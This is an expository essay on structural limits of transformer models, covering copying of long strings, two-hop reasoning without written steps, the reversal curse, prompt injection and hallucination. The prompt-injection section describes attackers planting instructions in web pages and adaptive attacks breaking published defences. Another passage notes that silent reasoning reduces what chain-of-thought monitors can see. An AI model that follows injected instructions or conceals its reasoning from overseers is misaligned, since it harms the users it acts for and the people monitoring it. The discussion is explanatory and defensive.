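One study classified tasks using C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. Under an idealised model of training, a theorem guarantees that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a C-RASP program exists for the task. Earlier experiments suggest that the transformer will fail on longer inputs if no such program exists, but no theorem proves this.

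For a string such as "k a m a t", a program exists for finding the letter after the first "a", but not for finding the letter after the last "a". Similarly, a program exists for copying a string with no repeated letters, but not for copying one with repeats. When a model copying "k a m a t" reaches an "a", the correct next letter depends on which "a" it is, because "m" follows the first and "t" follows the second. In theory, finding the letter before an "a" should be as easy as finding the letter after it.

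Veitsman and colleagues first gave these tasks to Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion weights, using prompts with examples and strings of 10 to 50 characters. The theory predicted the results poorly. Models copied strings with repeats almost perfectly but often failed to find the letter after the first "a". They were also consistently better at finding the letter to the right of a given letter than the one to its left, and at copying forwards than backwards. The researchers traced these differences to the pre-trained models' attention heads, where those that fetch the token after an earlier match were stronger than those that fetch the token before it.

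They then fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. This time the theory's predictions were correct for every task. The model was perfect on all six tasks for which a program exists and lost accuracy on all four for which none does. Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between left and right, a bias that came from pre-training, but not the limit that the theory had predicted.

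GPT-2 is small and old, and Veitsman and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may not matter for a model trained on very long inputs. But they found signs of it in larger models too. When Llama and Qwen models copied about 500 tokens of meaningless pseudo-Latin, their mistakes almost always began after a token that was followed by different tokens at different points in the text. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, probably because the meaning helped them track their position.

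*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with several pre-trained models, fine-tuned to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Each model copied strings almost perfectly up to a certain length, which varied by model, and failed abruptly beyond it. The practical risk is greatest for long strings with little meaning, such as DNA sequences or the identifiers that programmers use to track changes to code. A deployed model can avoid this risk by using a program to copy the text.

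### Reasoning without written steps

To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. If it writes down "86" first, each recall can happen in a separate forward pass. If it has to answer immediately, earlier layers must recall the age before later layers can recall the element. How many such steps a particular model can fit into one pass can only be found by testing.

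*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a failure on reasoning that takes only two steps. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on made-up facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could usually combine two of them when they wrote out their reasoning, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they answered directly.

Newer models do better with facts they learned in pre-training. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions like the one about Tesla, without letting them write out their reasoning.

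| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Pre-training repeats well-known facts in many different contexts, which may store them in a form that makes them easier to combine than a few made-up facts learned in fine-tuning. Progress has also been uneven, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing worse than Opus 4.

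*Physics of Language Models* (2026) shows how much training models can need to answer two-step questions. Researchers trained models from scratch and asked for a person's year of birth, which the models could find only through information about another person. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time, and smaller ones mostly scored close to chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage. Every model was at least 99 percent accurate when the question took only one step and there was no background text.

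The depth argument was therefore right that unwritten reasoning would be much weaker than written reasoning, but training has raised the limit on unwritten reasoning. Both models in the table have successors that can probably do more. This matters to people who monitor models by reading their chains of thought, because a model that can take more steps silently needs to write fewer of them down.

### Facts learned in one direction

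In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could name the work when given the composer, but when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", they were no more likely to answer "Uriah Hawthorne" than a random name. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent.

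This limit comes mainly from the training objective. Training a left-to-right model on that sentence teaches it to predict the title from the composer, but not the composer from the title. The network can handle the reversal, since Berglund and colleagues found that models answered correctly when the original sentence was in the prompt.

The obvious remedy is to train on both directions, and in 2024 Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding copies of the training text with the word order reversed but names left intact. Famous facts usually appear in both orders anyway. When a rare fact appears in only one order, ordinary left-to-right training still does little to teach a model the reverse, so the problem probably persists for such facts. Deployed models can often get around it by searching the web, or by listing likely candidates and checking each one in the direction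 they learned.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When an AI agent reads a web page for a user, the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the page as one sequence of tokens. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, but the attention formula treats all tokens alike, so the model has to learn from training what the markers mean and how much authority each part has. An attacker can therefore try prompt injection, which means putting instructions in the page in the hope that the model follows them.

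Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in that way, because language models have no built-in boundary between commands and data. It advised developers to limit the damage a successful attack could do. OpenAI said the same month that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

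Training has considerably reduced models' vulnerability to prompt injection. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser succeeded only about 1 percent of the time with its latest safeguards, but said this was still a meaningful risk. A month earlier, researchers from several laboratories had tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

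Despite the shared stream, a model could in principle learn to ignore every instruction in a web page. But nothing in the design guarantees that it will, and attackers look for the cases in which training failed. If a defence blocks 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

A security guarantee has to come from outside the network. In CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues described in 2025, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software controls what the system may do with information from that text. This makes the system less flexible, but its security doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

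### When forecasts expect too much of training

People have also made the opposite mistake of predicting that training would soon remove a limit. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that by 2025 language models would largely stop hallucinating, that is, presenting false statements as fact.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives a statistical argument for why base models get some facts wrong. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This argument would apply to other architectures too.

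Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for no answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

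$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p>t$. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with only 60 percent confidence scores higher on average by not answering.

Figures OpenAI published with the paper show how much this choice matters. They come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be difficult.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
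|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave no more correct answers, but it made about a third as many errors because it declined to answer half of the questions. It still answered a quarter of them incorrectly, so developers had not largely eliminated hallucination in 2025, at least on hard questions. Suleyman was right that nothing in the design prevented large improvements. But the improvements depended on developers rewarding models for expressing uncertainty, and the benchmarks they competed on rewarded guessing.
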